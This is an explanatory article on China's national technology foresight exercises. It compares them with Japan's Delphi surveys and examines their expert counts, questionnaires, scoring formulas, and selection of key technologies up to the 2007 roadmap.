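# How China's National Technology Foresight Surveys Experts and Selects Key Technologies

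## The Japanese model and China's first three exercises, to 1999

Since the 1980s, the Chinese government has run six national technology foresight exercises to gather expert judgement on future technologies for use in its science and technology plans. Technology foresight here means looking far ahead at science, technology, the economy and society to pick the research areas and new technologies likely to bring the greatest benefit, according to an article on the fifth exercise in the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2016). The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) commissions and pays for the exercises, and one of its institutes, the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED), conducts them. CASTED was called the National Research Center for Science and Technology for Development until December 2007. MOST also draws up the science and technology plans, as Liu noted in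 *Research Priorities and Priority-setting in China* (2009), so it is the main reader of the forecasts.

Most of these plans run for five years. A few run longer, such as the medium- and long-term plan for 2006–2020. Yuan (2022), in *History of S&T Foresight in China*, a set of slides from CASTED, matches each exercise to a plan:

| Exercise | Dates | Fields | Technologies | Plan served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
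| First | 1980s | not given | not given | Seventh plan |
| Second | 1992–1995 | 4 | 61 | Ninth five-year plan |
| Third | 1997–1999 | 10 | 220 | Tenth five-year plan |
| Fourth | 2003–2005 | 9 | 794 | Eleventh five-year plan; medium- and long-term plan |
| Fifth | 2013–2015 | 14 | 2,035 | Thirteenth five-year plan |
| Sixth | from 2018 | 16 + 1 | not given | Fourteenth five-year plan; new medium- and long-term plan |

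Some of these entries are uncertain. Yuan gives the sixth exercise's end date as "2000", an obvious misprint. *Technology Foresight surveys in China* (Tsujino and Yokoo, 2006) dates the start of the fourth to 2002, and 文汇报 gives 2,087 candidate technologies for the fifth. The eighth and twelfth five-year plans do not appear in the last column.

### How a Delphi survey works

China's fourth exercise centred on a Delphi survey, a technique that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. The Japanese government adopted the technique in 1971 and has repeated its national foresight about every five years since, in varying forms (Cuhls 2016). The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has been responsible for it since the fifth survey. Tsujino and Yokoo, who worked at NISTEP, found that the questionnaires in China's fourth exercise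 followed the Japanese model closely.

NISTEP's *The Fifth Technology Forecast Survey* (1992) defines the Delphi method as one in which many people answer the same questionnaire more than once, and from the second time on see the earlier results before answering. NISTEP calls this feedback the method's most important characteristic.

Specialist subcommittees first write the list of topics, each a brief statement of a single achievement, such as "Practical use of therapeutic methods that prevent cancer metastasis". *Results of the Sixth Technology Forecast Survey*, by Kuwahara, Suzuki and colleagues, reports 1,072 topics, of which 380 came unchanged from the fifth survey, 233 came from it with changes and 459 were new. The subcommittees also recommend people to survey. In the sixth survey, the organisers sent the first questionnaire only to those who had already agreed to take part.

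Each expert then fills in the first questionnaire without knowing how anyone else has answered. The organisers send out the same questions again with a summary of the group's answers. The summary carries no names, so an expert can see that most colleagues expect a technology ten years sooner, but not who they are. The expert may keep or change the first answer. In the fifth survey, NISTEP approached 3,334 people in July 1991, and 2,781 replied. It sent the second questionnaire to those 2,781 in December and got 2,385 back.

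Realization time is the year in which experts expect a topic to come about. The organisers sort the experts' answers from earliest to latest and mark the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along. They publish the halfway point, or median, as the forecast. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, shows how the gap between the two outer points narrows from one questionnaire round to the next. If a quarter of the experts expect a topic by 2004, half by 2007 and three quarters by 2012, the forecast is 2007 and the spread is eight years. After the second round, the spread might be five years.

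Yokoo attributes the narrower spread to some respondents dropping their first view and adopting the mainstream one. This can happen whether or not the mainstream view is right, so a narrower spread may not mean greater accuracy. Respondents also drop out between questionnaire rounds (396 did in the fifth survey), and those who stay may differ from those who leave. *技術予測調査の利用状況と今後の調査への要望について* (Okamoto and Kuwahara, 2000) includes a complaint from one respondent to the sixth survey that expecting people to change their minds under the influence of others suits mass society and has no place in science policy.

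A median doesn't reflect the views of the few experts who foresee a breakthrough, and Yokoo gives a case in which it was badly wrong. The median forecast in the sixth survey was that livestock would be cloned from somatic cells, the ordinary cells of the body, in 2015. News of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, came in February 1997, shortly after the experts had answered.

### What the Japanese surveys asked

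In the fifth survey, NISTEP asked five questions about each topic: how important it was, when it would be realized, whether it needed international joint development, how Japan's research compared with that of other countries, and what obstacles it faced. The sixth survey kept the first two questions and replaced the others with questions on expected effects, the leading countries, what the government should do, and problems that might follow.

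The importance question offers four answers: "high", "medium", "low" and "unnecessary". Kuwahara and colleagues turn them into a score by giving each answer a weight of 100, 50, 25 or 0 and taking the average:

Importance index = (100 × high + 50 × medium + 25 × low) ÷ all answers

Each word in the formula stands for the number of experts who chose that answer. If 120 of 200 experts choose "high", 50 "medium", 20 "low" and 10 "unnecessary", the sum is 12,000 + 2,500 + 500 = 15,000, and the index is 15,000 ÷ 200 = 75. The index ranges from 0, if everyone chooses "unnecessary", to 100, if everyone chooses "high".

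The chosen weights favor topics with enthusiastic supporters, because the step from "medium" to "high" is worth 50 points and each lower step only 25. With evenly spaced weights (100, 66.7, 33.3 and 0), the same 200 answers would give a score of 80. The average also hides disagreement. A topic scores 50 if every expert rates it "medium", but also if half rate it "high" and half "unnecessary", though a ministry would presumably want to treat the two cases very differently.

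The experts also had trouble estimating realization times. Many topics named a stage of development, such as "practical use" or "widespread use", and the experts did not agree on what these words meant. One told the organisers that differences in interpretation could shift an answer by five to ten years, as much as many of the differences the survey was meant to measure. Others were unsure whether to say what would happen or what ought to happen. NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005) explains that in the eighth survey the organisers generally removed the stages from the wording and asked for two dates, one for technical realization and one for use in society.

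Nobody has really checked how accurate the predicted dates were. Yokoo reports that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part by the time of the ninth, but the assessors did not compare the expected year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine. Many of these topics had also come true only in part. When Kuwahara and colleagues reassessed 549 topics from the second survey twenty years later, they counted 21 per cent as fully realized and another 42 per cent as partly realized.

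When asked which countries led, experts in the sixth survey could tick as many as they liked from a list that included the United States, the European Union and Japan. The United States came first in 11 of 14 fields. Kuwahara and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of technical levels and compare the results to "popularity votes". They explain that countries about which little news reaches Japan do badly, while Japan does well because Japanese committees wrote the topics. The format also seriously limits the survey's use to a country that wants to know how far behind it is, because a tick beside "USA" doesn't show the size of the lead.

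The question on obstacles changed most between the two surveys. The fifth asked experts what was holding a topic back, and they named technical difficulty far more often than cost or funding. The sixth asked about harm a technology might do to nature, safety, morals or society. At least one respondent was unsure whether the question meant barriers to reaching the goal or dangers after reaching it.

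Okamoto and Kuwahara also asked buyers of the sixth report, most of them in companies, which information had interested them. Of the 175 who replied, 74 per cent named realization time, 15 per cent importance and 7 per cent the leading countries. Importance and leading countries are more useful to a ministry deciding what to fund. By 1994, Germany and France had both already run surveys with the questionnaire from Japan's fifth survey.

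### China's plans and forecasts before 2002

*Foresight for Policymaking* (Mu, 2017), a presentation by a director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), traces Chinese foresight in a broad sense to the twelve-year science plan for 1956–1967. More than a thousand leading scientists helped select technologies, set priorities and distribute resources, using a method that Mu likens to a Delphi survey.

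The likeness is loose. In *“十二年科技规划”的制定、作用及其启示*, the historian Hu Weijia (胡, 2006) describes a planning commission that began work in March 1956 and had a draft of several million characters by late August. After discussion and revision, the party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it. The plan named 57 major tasks and 616 central problems, and arranged the scientific disciplines around the tasks. Many experts worked on a common text, which is a kind of feedback. But Hu mentions no questionnaire, separate answers or statistics, and in an open committee everybody knows who holds which opinion.

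The planners of 1956 also had less need for a forecast. They aimed to bring the fields China most lacked close to the level of the Soviet Union and other great powers within twelve years, and could therefore look abroad to see what to develop. 胡 argues that this became harder as China built up its industry and narrowed the gap, because a plan then had to predict where science and technology were going. The 1978 plan was also weak because scientists and science administrators wrote it largely among themselves, with little way of representing what the economy needed. The government later cut its 108 key projects to 38.

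Yuan places the first exercise in the reaction against this style of planning, which the slides call "blind and arrogant". In 1979 enthusiasts founded the Chinese Society for Futures Studies, which translated and published books on forecasting. *关于我国技术政策的初析*, by Ma Juzheng (马) of the research centre of the State Science and Technology Commission, MOST's predecessor, dates large-scale work on technology policy to the years after 1983. During the 1980s the commission also brought experts together to forecast developments in its priority areas. One project, on China's science and technology in the year 2000, covered the country's scientific strength, its basic needs and the organisation of its research system, a much wider subject than a list of technologies with dates. Yuan does not give the number of experts or topics or say how the experts reached their conclusions, so it is unclear whether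 they answered questions separately or discussed them as a group.

In the 1990s the purpose became narrower. Governments abroad were listing "key technologies" of national importance, and Yuan describes China's work in that decade as part of the same competition. The ten-year plan and eighth five-year plan outline of 1991 called for research on long-term strategy and priority areas. The State Planning Commission studied the key technologies for the next ten years of economic development, while the science commission ran the two projects that Yuan counts as the second and third exercises. Mu lists them as the National Key Technology Selection of 1992–1995 and the Technology Forecast of National Key Domains of 1997–1999.

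The titles suggest a move from choosing technologies to forecasting them, but there is little evidence to test this. Yuan gives 4 fields and 61 technologies for the second exercise and 10 fields and 220 technologies for the third. Neither Yuan nor Mu names the fields, describes the questions or says how many experts took part. The two totals are also hard to interpret. For the fifth exercise, Yuan's figure is roughly the number of candidates that went into the survey, from which the organisers later chose 280. Because the second exercise was called a "selection", its 61 technologies could just as well be the ones left at the end. In that case, the figures that rise steeply down the table's column count different things.

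It is also uncertain whether the experts of the 1990s filled in Delphi questionnaires. Tsujino and Yokoo call the surveys that MOST and CAS began in 2002 the first at national level in connection with science and technology planning, and mention earlier ones only in Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan. This is consistent with Yuan's count if the first three exercises used other methods. Kuwahara and colleagues also omit China from their list of forecasts abroad, although the list includes small surveys in Indonesia and the Netherlands and the second Chinese exercise had already finished. Both sources are Japanese, however, and could easily have missed work that the Chinese commission kept for its own use.

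The exercises' influence on the plans is also unclear. Yuan says only that each exercise provided "reference" for a plan. Mu, whose academy has its own foresight programme, says that foresight had no systematic and direct link to policymaking before 2012. The dates of the second exercise give this claim some support. The science commission started drafting the ninth five-year plan in October 1994, according to 胡, but the selection of key technologies continued into 1995.

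## The 2002–2005 survey: topics, experts, dates and gaps

The fourth exercise is the first whose topics, respondents and questions are recorded in any detail. MOST wanted it to identify the technologies that mattered most to China's economy and society for its next plans. The organisers first studied what the country needed and drew up a list of topics. They then ran a two-round Delphi survey and finally selected key technologies.

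### From ten needs to 483 topics

Tsujino and Yokoo list the ten needs that the organisers examined: a better industrial structure, agriculture, high-tech industry, pressure from international trade, urbanisation, population and health, sustainable use of resources, a better mix of energy sources, the environment, and national security. Wu (2007) reports that about 20 people directed the exercise, a group under the Institute of Economics of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences studied the needs, and a group of specialists in each field proposed the topics. Wu's master's thesis from Taiwan, *Designing Taiwanese Technology Foresight Operation Process*, draws on the Chinese reports.

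It is unclear how much the needs shaped the list. Tsujino and Yokoo say only that the analysis of needs contributed to the choice of topics, and the organisers began with fields of technology that any industrial country might have picked. In 2002–2004 they surveyed information and communications, biotechnology and life science, and new materials. In 2004–2005 they surveyed energy, resources and environment, and advanced manufacturing. Agriculture and health were among the ten needs, but neither had its own field at this stage. Agricultural topics came under biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, and medical topics mostly under biotechnology.

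For the first three fields, the organisers collected suggestions by questionnaire and held more than 40 seminars, with a total attendance of about 1,000. They ended with 222 topics, according to *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2004), written by members of the team at MOST's research centre. For the next three fields, they cut some 500 candidates to 261, according to *Technology Planning in Major Asian Countries* (Johnston, 2005), a study for an Australian government working group. That makes 483 topics in 42 sub-domains. Johnston gives 218 topics for the first three fields, but this must be a slip, because his total is also 483, which requires 222.

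Johnston, who had access to much of the original data, found that the topics in information technology and manufacturing were mostly well defined, while those in energy, and especially in resources and environment, were vague. One of his examples is "drinking water security technology". An expert can say how important safe drinking water is to China, but can hardly predict the year in which a technology described so vaguely will be achieved. The organisers did attach a note of 500 to 800 characters to each of the 261 later topics, giving its main technical parameters and the state of development in China and abroad, so respondents had more information than the title alone.

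Yuan's table gives 9 fields and 794 technologies for this exercise. The other three fields are almost certainly agriculture, public safety, and population and health, which the organisers began to survey in autumn 2005. If Yuan's total is right, these three had 311 topics together. A total of about 800 is also supported by 文汇报, which reports that the fifth exercise had 2.6 times as many candidate technologies as the fourth. The late fields can't have had much influence on the medium- and long-term plan, because the government announced it in February 2006, only months after work on them began. The figures below cover only the first six fields.

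### Who answered

The specialists who proposed the topics in a field also recommended the experts to survey, and the directing group approved both lists. Wu reports that the organisers aimed for 300 to 500 experts per field, from government, companies, universities and research institutes, with some from abroad. Asking specialists to recommend experts is a practical way to find people who know a subject, but it also means that the same small group chose both the topics and the respondents.

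In the second group of three fields, 34 per cent of the experts worked at universities, 32 per cent at companies, 27 per cent at research institutes and 3 per cent in government. Companies were well represented in a survey with many questions about industry.

The published numbers of respondents differ, partly because they cover different fields and different stages. Gong and Cheng (2010), in *China's technology foresight*, add another figure for the second questionnaire round:

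| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,300 | Yang and colleagues; Wu | Experts invited, first three fields |
| 46.8 per cent | Yang and colleagues | Share answering in the second round, first three fields |
| Over 600 | Wu | Experts taking part, first three fields |
| 488, then 475 | Wu | Respondents in the first and second rounds, next three fields |
| 929 | Tsujino and Yokoo | Second-round respondents, six fields |
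| About 1,000 | Gong and Cheng | Second-round respondents, six fields |
| 5,200, of whom 38 per cent answered | Johnston | Experts surveyed, six fields |

A 46.8 per cent response from 1,300 people would be about 608, which agrees with Wu's "over 600". But if 475 of the 929 second-round respondents answered on the later fields, only 454 are left for the first three. For the second round, 454 looks more likely, because Tsujino and Yokoo give 130 to 180 respondents per field, and 600 people across three fields would average 200. The 600 may include some who answered only the first questionnaire, although Yang and colleagues give their percentage for the second.

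Johnston's figures imply almost 2,000 answers, about twice as many as anyone else reports. He may have added together the questionnaires returned in each round, which would count most people twice. 文汇报 says that the fifth exercise's 31,000 experts were ten times as many as took part in the previous one, which implies about 3,100. That could be everyone the organisers approached in all nine fields.

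Whichever count is right, roughly 1,000 people gave the final answers on 483 topics. Resources and environment had 100 topics with 17 questions on each, so an expert who answered everything would have given 1,700 answers and then gone through them again in the second round. Most experts did not answer everything. In the second three fields, an average of 107 experts answered on each topic in the second round, about two thirds of the respondents in a field. The number of respondents fell by only 13 between the rounds, or under 3 per cent, compared with 14 per cent in Japan's fifth survey.

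### The seventeen questions

Tsujino and Yokoo, Johnston, and Wu each describe some of the 17 questions, and their three accounts together cover 16. One of these asked how familiar the expert was with the topic. The table lists the other 15 alongside the questions in Japan's fifth and sixth surveys.

| Subject | China's fourth exercise | Nearest Japanese question |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Importance to China | Importance |
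| Date | Time of realization in industry | Realization time |
| Effects | On high-tech industry, existing industry, international competitiveness, environment and resources, quality of life | Expected effects (sixth) |
| Security | Effect on national security | None |
| Commercial prospects | Outlook for industrialization, its cost, chance of obtaining intellectual property rights | None |
| National position | Level compared with leading countries, strength of the research base | Comparison with other countries (fifth); leading countries (sixth) |
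| Action | Own research, joint development or import; government measures | International joint development (fifth); government action (sixth) |

China departed most from the model by stressing industry. Three of the five questions about effects concerned industry, and the organisers added three more on whether a technology could become a product, what that would cost, and whether China could own the rights to it. Johnston notes that the question about rights looked only five years ahead. These questions suited a country that had been buying much of its technology abroad and, under the medium- and long-term plan, aimed to cut its dependence on foreign technology to 30 per cent or less by 2020.

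The Chinese organisers also asked for only one date, when a technology would reach industry, whereas NISTEP's eighth survey had two. A single industrial date suits a ministry that wants products, but readers can't tell from a late date whether experts expected the research or the manufacturing to be slow.

The Chinese questionnaire offered five grades of importance, while the Japanese one offered four. Johnston points out that the organisers did not define importance as economic, social or scientific, so each expert made an overall judgement, as in Japan. Two experts could therefore give a topic the same grade for unrelated reasons.

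None of the 16 questions covers the harm a technology might do, although the sixth Japanese survey had a question on this. The organisers assigned the subject to the specialist groups, whose task included studying issues such as bioethics. They asked the experts about national security but left the answers out of the published reports. Security was also one of the ten needs, so without those answers an outside reader cannot tell how much it affected the priorities.

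Tsujino and Yokoo also note that the Chinese reports highlight breakthroughs likely to happen in China itself within ten years, among them next-generation mobile communications, human functional genomics and nanochips, while the Japanese survey did not consider Japan's outlook separately. A forecast date for China itself is more useful to a country that is catching up, but it is a different kind of forecast, because if a technology already exists abroad, the expert is estimating how fast China can learn to make it.

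Johnston also points out that in all such surveys, respondents can mostly answer only what the organisers thought to ask. For the second three fields, the organisers partly addressed this limit by adding open questions to the first questionnaire round, such as which science and technology would be essential to solving China's energy problems over the next 15 years.

### How far behind the experts placed China

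The experts put China behind the leading countries in almost everything. Wu gives the number of topics in each category:

| Field | Topics | China ahead | Level | About 5 years behind | 6–10 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 75 | 1 | 5 | 66 | 3 |
| Biotechnology and life science | 83 | 0 | 7 | 76 | 0 |
| New materials | 64 | 0 | 6 | 49 | 9 |
| Energy | 83 | 0 | 2 | 81 | 0 |
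| Resources and environment | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99 | 1 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 78 | 0 | 0 | 52 | 26 |
| Total | 483 | 1 | 20 | 423 | 39 |

The "about 5 years" column contains 423 topics, 88 per cent of the total. China led on only one topic, computer processing of Chinese, where it had little foreign competition, and Tsujino and Yokoo rate it as merely level even there.

The experts thought China had caught up on topics including the genetic engineering of plants, the cloning of animals from somatic cells, shape-memory materials, safety systems for very large power grids, and TD-SCDMA, a third-generation mobile phone standard that China had developed itself. Manufacturing was furthest behind, with a third of its topics in the last column. The weak spots Johnston lists include heavy gas turbines, equipment for deepwater oil and gas, 64-bit processors, and integrated circuits with features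 smaller than 45 nanometres.

China's standing in research and in production could differ widely within one field. The experts considered China equal to the leading countries in making nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, but well behind in applying them to integrated circuits. Ratings of China's research base, which the survey asked about separately, also differed from ratings of its gap with the leading countries. Johnston lists the design and manufacture of large nuclear power units among China's relative strengths, although they belong to manufacturing, where no topic had reached the level of the leading countries.

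The category "five years behind" probably covers every lag from one year to five, since the next category starts at six. Johnston describes it as "up to 5 years" in his analysis, but his summary says that China trailed by "five or more years" in most areas. Wu gives the figure as five years, as do Tsujino and Yokoo. If the category is a range, it groups topics on which China was two years behind with those on which it was five years behind, and the average gap could be well under five years.

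Many of the experts also worked in the fields they were judging. A researcher who hopes for funding has a reason to report a lag, and one who has already received it has a reason to report progress. These motives may cancel out, but the answers don't show whether they do. The ranking of fields is probably more reliable than the estimated gaps in years, since a general tendency to be modest or boastful would affect all six fields.

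When asked how to close the gap, the experts preferred Chinese research for 63 per cent of topics and joint projects with foreign partners for 37 per cent. Joint projects were most popular in information and communications (59 per cent) and biotechnology (48 per cent). The experts evidently wanted foreign help even in some fields where China was not weakest, because it was no more than five years behind in any biotechnology topic. Foreign partners may have more reason to cooperate with a country that has something to offer, but the experts were not asked to explain their choice.

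### The forecast dates and what became of them

The organisers looked ahead to 2015 for the first three fields and to 2020 for the others, because they thought energy and resource technologies changed more slowly. According to Wu, they chose 10 to 15 years because a new field takes about that long to produce results, and a forecast of this length can still guide large research projects. Japan's twelfth survey looks about 30 years ahead, to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to take part, *【アンケート】第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024).

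Johnston reports that the experts expected most topics in information technology and biotechnology by 2012, most of those in new materials, energy, and resources and environment by 2013, and most in manufacturing by 2014. The dates differ little between fields, even though a third of the manufacturing topics were six to ten years behind and almost all the energy topics about five. The short horizon may have narrowed the range of dates. Experts who know that a survey covers only the period to 2015 or 2020 may hesitate to give a later date, and the organisers had chosen topics that they thought China had a chance of achieving.

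Both horizons have now passed, so anyone with the full list could compare the forecasts with what happened. Neither MOST nor CASTED appears to have published such a comparison. *Technology foreseeing effect evaluation* (Huang and Liang, 2021), a Chinese review of how countries assess their foresight, takes its main cases from Britain, Austria, Japan and South Korea. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), which runs separate foresight studies with China's natural science foundation, has evaluated its own work, but the evaluation described in *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* (周, 张 and colleagues, 2024) covers the methods and the influence of the results, not whether the forecasts came true.

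Japan makes such checks regularly. NISTEP's report on the eighth survey has an appendix on how far the topics from the first four surveys had come true, and Kuroki and Yokoo (2023), in *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, reassess Delphi topics after 20 years. For the surveys of the 1990s, the assessors made a preliminary judgement of each topic and looked for public evidence that it had come true. They then sent a network of experts a questionnaire about the topics they could not settle objectively, and made the final judgements in meetings.

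In NISTEP's 2010 assessment of Japan's first five surveys, topics on the environment, safety, health and life science came true more often than those on transport and energy. Topics that experts had expected early came true more often than those they had expected late, and topics of low importance came true less often. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure, and cost was often a second reason in energy and infrastructure.

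The Japanese results don't apply directly to China's survey. They suggest that China's short horizon should have made its forecasts easier, and that its energy forecasts are the most doubtful. But Japan's assessors mostly ask whether something has happened at all, and China's experts could be fairly sure that it would for a technology other countries already had. A useful check of the Chinese forecasts would have to compare the expected year with the actual one.

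Any check of the forecasts' accuracy would also have to account for the effect of the government's plan. The ministry that surveyed the experts was drawing up a plan to support the kinds of technologies they named as important. If a topic was realized on time, the experts may have predicted it well, or government funding may have made it happen. Johnston thought the accuracy of the forecasts mattered less than how far they would shape Chinese investment.

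## From survey answers to key technologies, 2002–2007

MOST's researchers converted the answers to 17 questions on each topic into scores and ranked the topics. They then gave the highest-ranked topics to panels of experts, who made the final choice of a short list of priorities.

### Scores for importance and economic value

Yang and colleagues calculated single and composite indexes for the 222 topics in the first three fields. Each single index summarized the answers on one subject, such as importance, the effect on high-tech industry or the effect on traditional industry. Each composite index combined several single indexes. The two main composites were a technology index and an economic index.

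Neither Johnston nor Wu gives the weights used to calculate the single indices. The highest importance score Johnston reports is 97.3, for information security. If the five grades of importance had evenly spaced weights from 100 to 0, at least 89 per cent of the experts must have chosen the top grade. Seventeen topics scored above 90, ten of them in information and communications.

The table combines Wu's average scores with Johnston's counts. The last column shows how many of the ten topics with the greatest economic value in each field were also among the 100 most important topics overall.

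| Field | Topics | Average importance | Topics in the top 100 | Economic top ten also in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | 75 | 75.4 | 26 | 4 |
| Biotechnology and life science | 83 | 74.7 | 22 | 5 |
| New materials | 64 | 73.4 | 11 | 3 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 78 | 72.8 | 16 | 1 |
| Resources and environment | 100 | 70.9 | 20 | 2 |
| Energy | 83 | 69.2 | 5 | 0 |

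The averages are only about six points apart, yet a third of the information topics reached the top 100, compared with only 6 per cent of the energy topics. Comparing fields this way is risky because different experts graded each field, without a common definition of importance. Johnston found that in information technology and biotechnology, but not in the other four fields, the important topics were largely the ones that would help high-tech industry.

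Johnston gives a formula only for the economic index. It combines the outlook for industrialization (E), the effect on international competitiveness (C) and the cost of industrialization, which Johnston writes as 100 − M. The printed formula is ambiguous. Taken literally, it divides E + C by 100 and then subtracts M, so that cost would decide almost everything. The likelier meaning is:

Economic index = (E + C) ÷ (100 − M)

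Since 100 − M stands for the cost, M must be high when a technology is cheap. In an invented example, a cheap technology with E = 80, C = 70 and M = 60 has an index of 150 ÷ 40 = 3.75. It ranks above a more promising but expensive technology with E = 90, C = 90 and M = 40, whose index is 180 ÷ 60 = 3. If the researchers had averaged E, C and M instead, the expensive technology would have ranked higher, by 73.3 to 70.

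The economic ranking favoured fairly ordinary technologies. New construction materials came first, followed by low-cost, high-performance steel and the processing of farm products. Information security and supercomputer design, two of the three most important topics, were not in the top ten.

Yang and colleagues nevertheless found a significant correlation between the technology index and the economic index, whereas Johnston noted a "lack of correlation" between importance and economic contribution. These findings conflict less than they seem to. Of the 60 topics in the six economic top tens, 15 were among the 100 most important, compared with the 12 or 13 expected by chance. But in the first three fields, the only ones available to Yang and colleagues, the overlap was 12 topics, compared with about 8 expected by chance. In the other three it was 3, compared with about 5. The technology index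 may also differ considerably from the importance index. And with 222 topics, a correlation as weak as 0.13 is significant by the usual test, so the technology and economic rankings need not have been very similar.

Yang and colleagues also found that topics with a large effect on traditional industry tended to score well on the economic index. They reported no such correlation for the effect on high-tech industry. The finding mattered for policy because, according to Tsujino and Yokoo, the Chinese researchers argued that the country would depend on its existing industries for another five to ten years and had to speed up innovation in them. But the correlation may be partly a product of the survey questions. A technology for existing factories already has buyers and equipment, so experts would expect it to be easier to industrialize.

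### From ranked topics to 21 key technologies

The researchers could build on an earlier selection. Wu reports that the study completed in 1995 first defined a "national key technology", set principles for choosing them and picked 24. Yuan gives a figure of 61 technologies for the same study, which may count candidates or a different stage of the work.

From the 222 topics, Yang's team selected 21 national key technologies, each a cluster of several topics. Wu's most detailed account of the procedure covers the next three fields, where the work ran from February to May 2005. Each field's specialist group ranked its topics by the composite indices and took the highest-ranked ones to a panel, which chose the key technologies for that field. The group directing the whole exercise then chose the national key technologies, using expert discussions and special investigations.

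This directing group looked especially for technologies that appeared in more than one field, or once as research and once as an application. It would have noticed a case like deepwater oil and gas, where exploration technology was a topic under energy and the equipment was a topic under manufacturing. For each technology selected, the researchers described foreign trends (including patents and papers), China's position, and the priorities for development.

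Clustering makes sense for a ministry, which funds programmes larger than a single topic, but it weakens the link between the survey results and the final selection. A cluster has no importance score of its own unless someone decides how to combine its members' scores, and a panel can add a weak topic to a strong cluster. Tsujino and Yokoo report that MOST recorded the nationally important technologies in separate internal documents. Readers of the published survey reports therefore cannot tell how often the panels passed over a high-scoring topic.

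### The Chinese Academy of Sciences' own survey

While MOST was surveying its experts, CAS ran its own Delphi survey through its Institute of Policy and Management. Between 2003 and 2005 the survey covered 409 topics in 32 sub-areas of four fields: information, communications and electronics; energy; materials; and biology and drugs. CAS then added manufacturing, resources and environment, chemistry and space, and as of January 2007 it had recently finished all eight fields, according to Bio-equip's *CAS researchers conduct technology foresight towards 2020* (2007).

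The academy's researchers started with six visions of Chinese society in 2020 as the basis for choosing topics. The visions were of a globalized, industrialized, informed, urbanized, recycling and consuming society. Some included figures; in the urban vision, 200 million people would leave the countryside and 64 per cent of the population would live in towns.

The report on the first four fields lists 268 sub-area experts and 975 questionnaire respondents. Tsujino and Yokoo found that very few people were in both groups.

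Respondents rated each topic's importance for economic growth, quality of life and national security on a four-grade scale from "very important" to "not important". They also rated their own knowledge of the subject on a four-grade scale, and the researchers gave more weight to answers from those who reported knowing more.

An invented example shows the effect of this weighting. Suppose "very important" counts 100 and "important" 50, and that a very well informed expert has a weight of 4 and a relatively informed one a weight of 2. Four very well informed experts answer "very important" and six relatively informed ones answer "important". The weighted score is:

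(4 × 4 × 100 + 6 × 2 × 50) ÷ (4 × 4 + 6 × 2) = 2,200 ÷ 28 = 78.6

Without the weights, the result would be 70. The weighting reduces the influence of guesses by people who know little about a topic. But it also gives more influence to people who work on the topic and stand to gain from its selection.

The researchers then combined the three scores by taking the root-sum-square, which means squaring each score, adding the squares and taking the square root:

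Overall importance = √(growth² + quality of life² + security²)

Here are three invented topics:

| Topic | Growth | Quality of life | Security | Total | Overall importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 150 | 99.5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 86.6 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90.0 |

A and B have the same total, but A comes out well ahead because its three scores are more spread out. The sum of the squares always equals a third of the squared total, which is 7,500 for both topics, plus the squared distances of the scores from their average. These distances are zero for B and 40, 20 and 20 for A, so their squares add 2,400 to A's sum.

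Topic C even ranks above B, despite being useless for quality of life and security. A government might well want such a rule, because a simple average would push a technology down the list if it was vital to defence but did nothing for household incomes. The rule is poorly suited to finding technologies that serve several needs.

The academy's team rated China's research by averaging the answers, counting "leads the world" as 1 point, "close to world level" as 0.5 and "trails the world" as 0. In another invented example, if 20 of 200 respondents say that China leads, 100 that it is close and 80 that it trails, the score is (20 + 50) ÷ 200 = 0.35.

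China's best topic scored 0.31 in information, 0.56 in energy, 0.60 in materials and 0.53 in biology, while the leading country in each area scored at least 0.7. Many priorities scored far lower, including microprocessors capable of a trillion operations a second (0.05) and 10-nanometre chip processing (0.07). Very large power grids scored 0.40. MOST's experts had also rated power grids highly and chips poorly, which makes both results more believable, though the two surveys may have reached some of the same people. The academy's scores cannot be converted into years, so they don't help determine how long MOST's "five-year" gaps were.

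Counting ties, the respondents put the United States first in 367 of the 409 topics, Japan in 24, the European Union in 18, Russia in two and South Africa in one. Japan led mostly in materials, but also in three topics on Chinese herbal medicine. In the four later fields, according to Mu, the United States led in 291 topics, the European Union in 21, Japan in 19 and Russia in three.

Respondents could tick any of six obstacles: feasibility, commercial potential, regulation and standards, skilled people, research funding, and basic infrastructure. The report gives results for only a few topics. Among these, funding was most often the main obstacle, and skilled people or infrastructure often came second. In Japan's fifth survey, the main obstacle was technical difficulty. The Chinese result is plausible for a country developing technologies that already existed elsewhere and were known to work.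 Researchers who depend on grants could also be expected to name funding.

Tsujino and Yokoo complain that the academy's January 2006 report gives only the order of importance and doesn't describe the calculations. It usually lists only the top ten topics for each field and question. Without the weights or the three separate scores, a reader can't tell whether a topic ranked high because it scored well on all three or exceptionally well on one. The academy's team later published a journal article on the exercise, *'Technology foresight towards 2020 in China'* (Mu, Ren and colleagues, 2008), which may explain more.

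The academy also departed from its own ranking. In 2005 it published expert commentaries on the 44 technologies it then considered most important. Tsujino and Yokoo's comparison shows that only 27 of them were in the top 100 for overall importance. Eight of the 11 energy technologies ranked outside the top 100. Two of the 44, including brain-like artificial intelligence, had not been in the survey.

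### The 2007 roadmap

MOST continued its own survey until it had covered nine fields. *National technology roadmapping of China* (Li, 2010) gives the number of experts as 1,400. This is consistent with the 929 who had answered on the first six fields, since it leaves about 157 for each of the other three, close to the average of 155 for the first six.

The ministry's team then listed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of every candidate technology (a SWOT analysis). The survey had already asked about some of these, such as China's research base and how far China was behind the leading countries. But a SWOT analysis doesn't combine them into a single score, so someone still has to decide, for example, whether a large market outweighs a weak research base.

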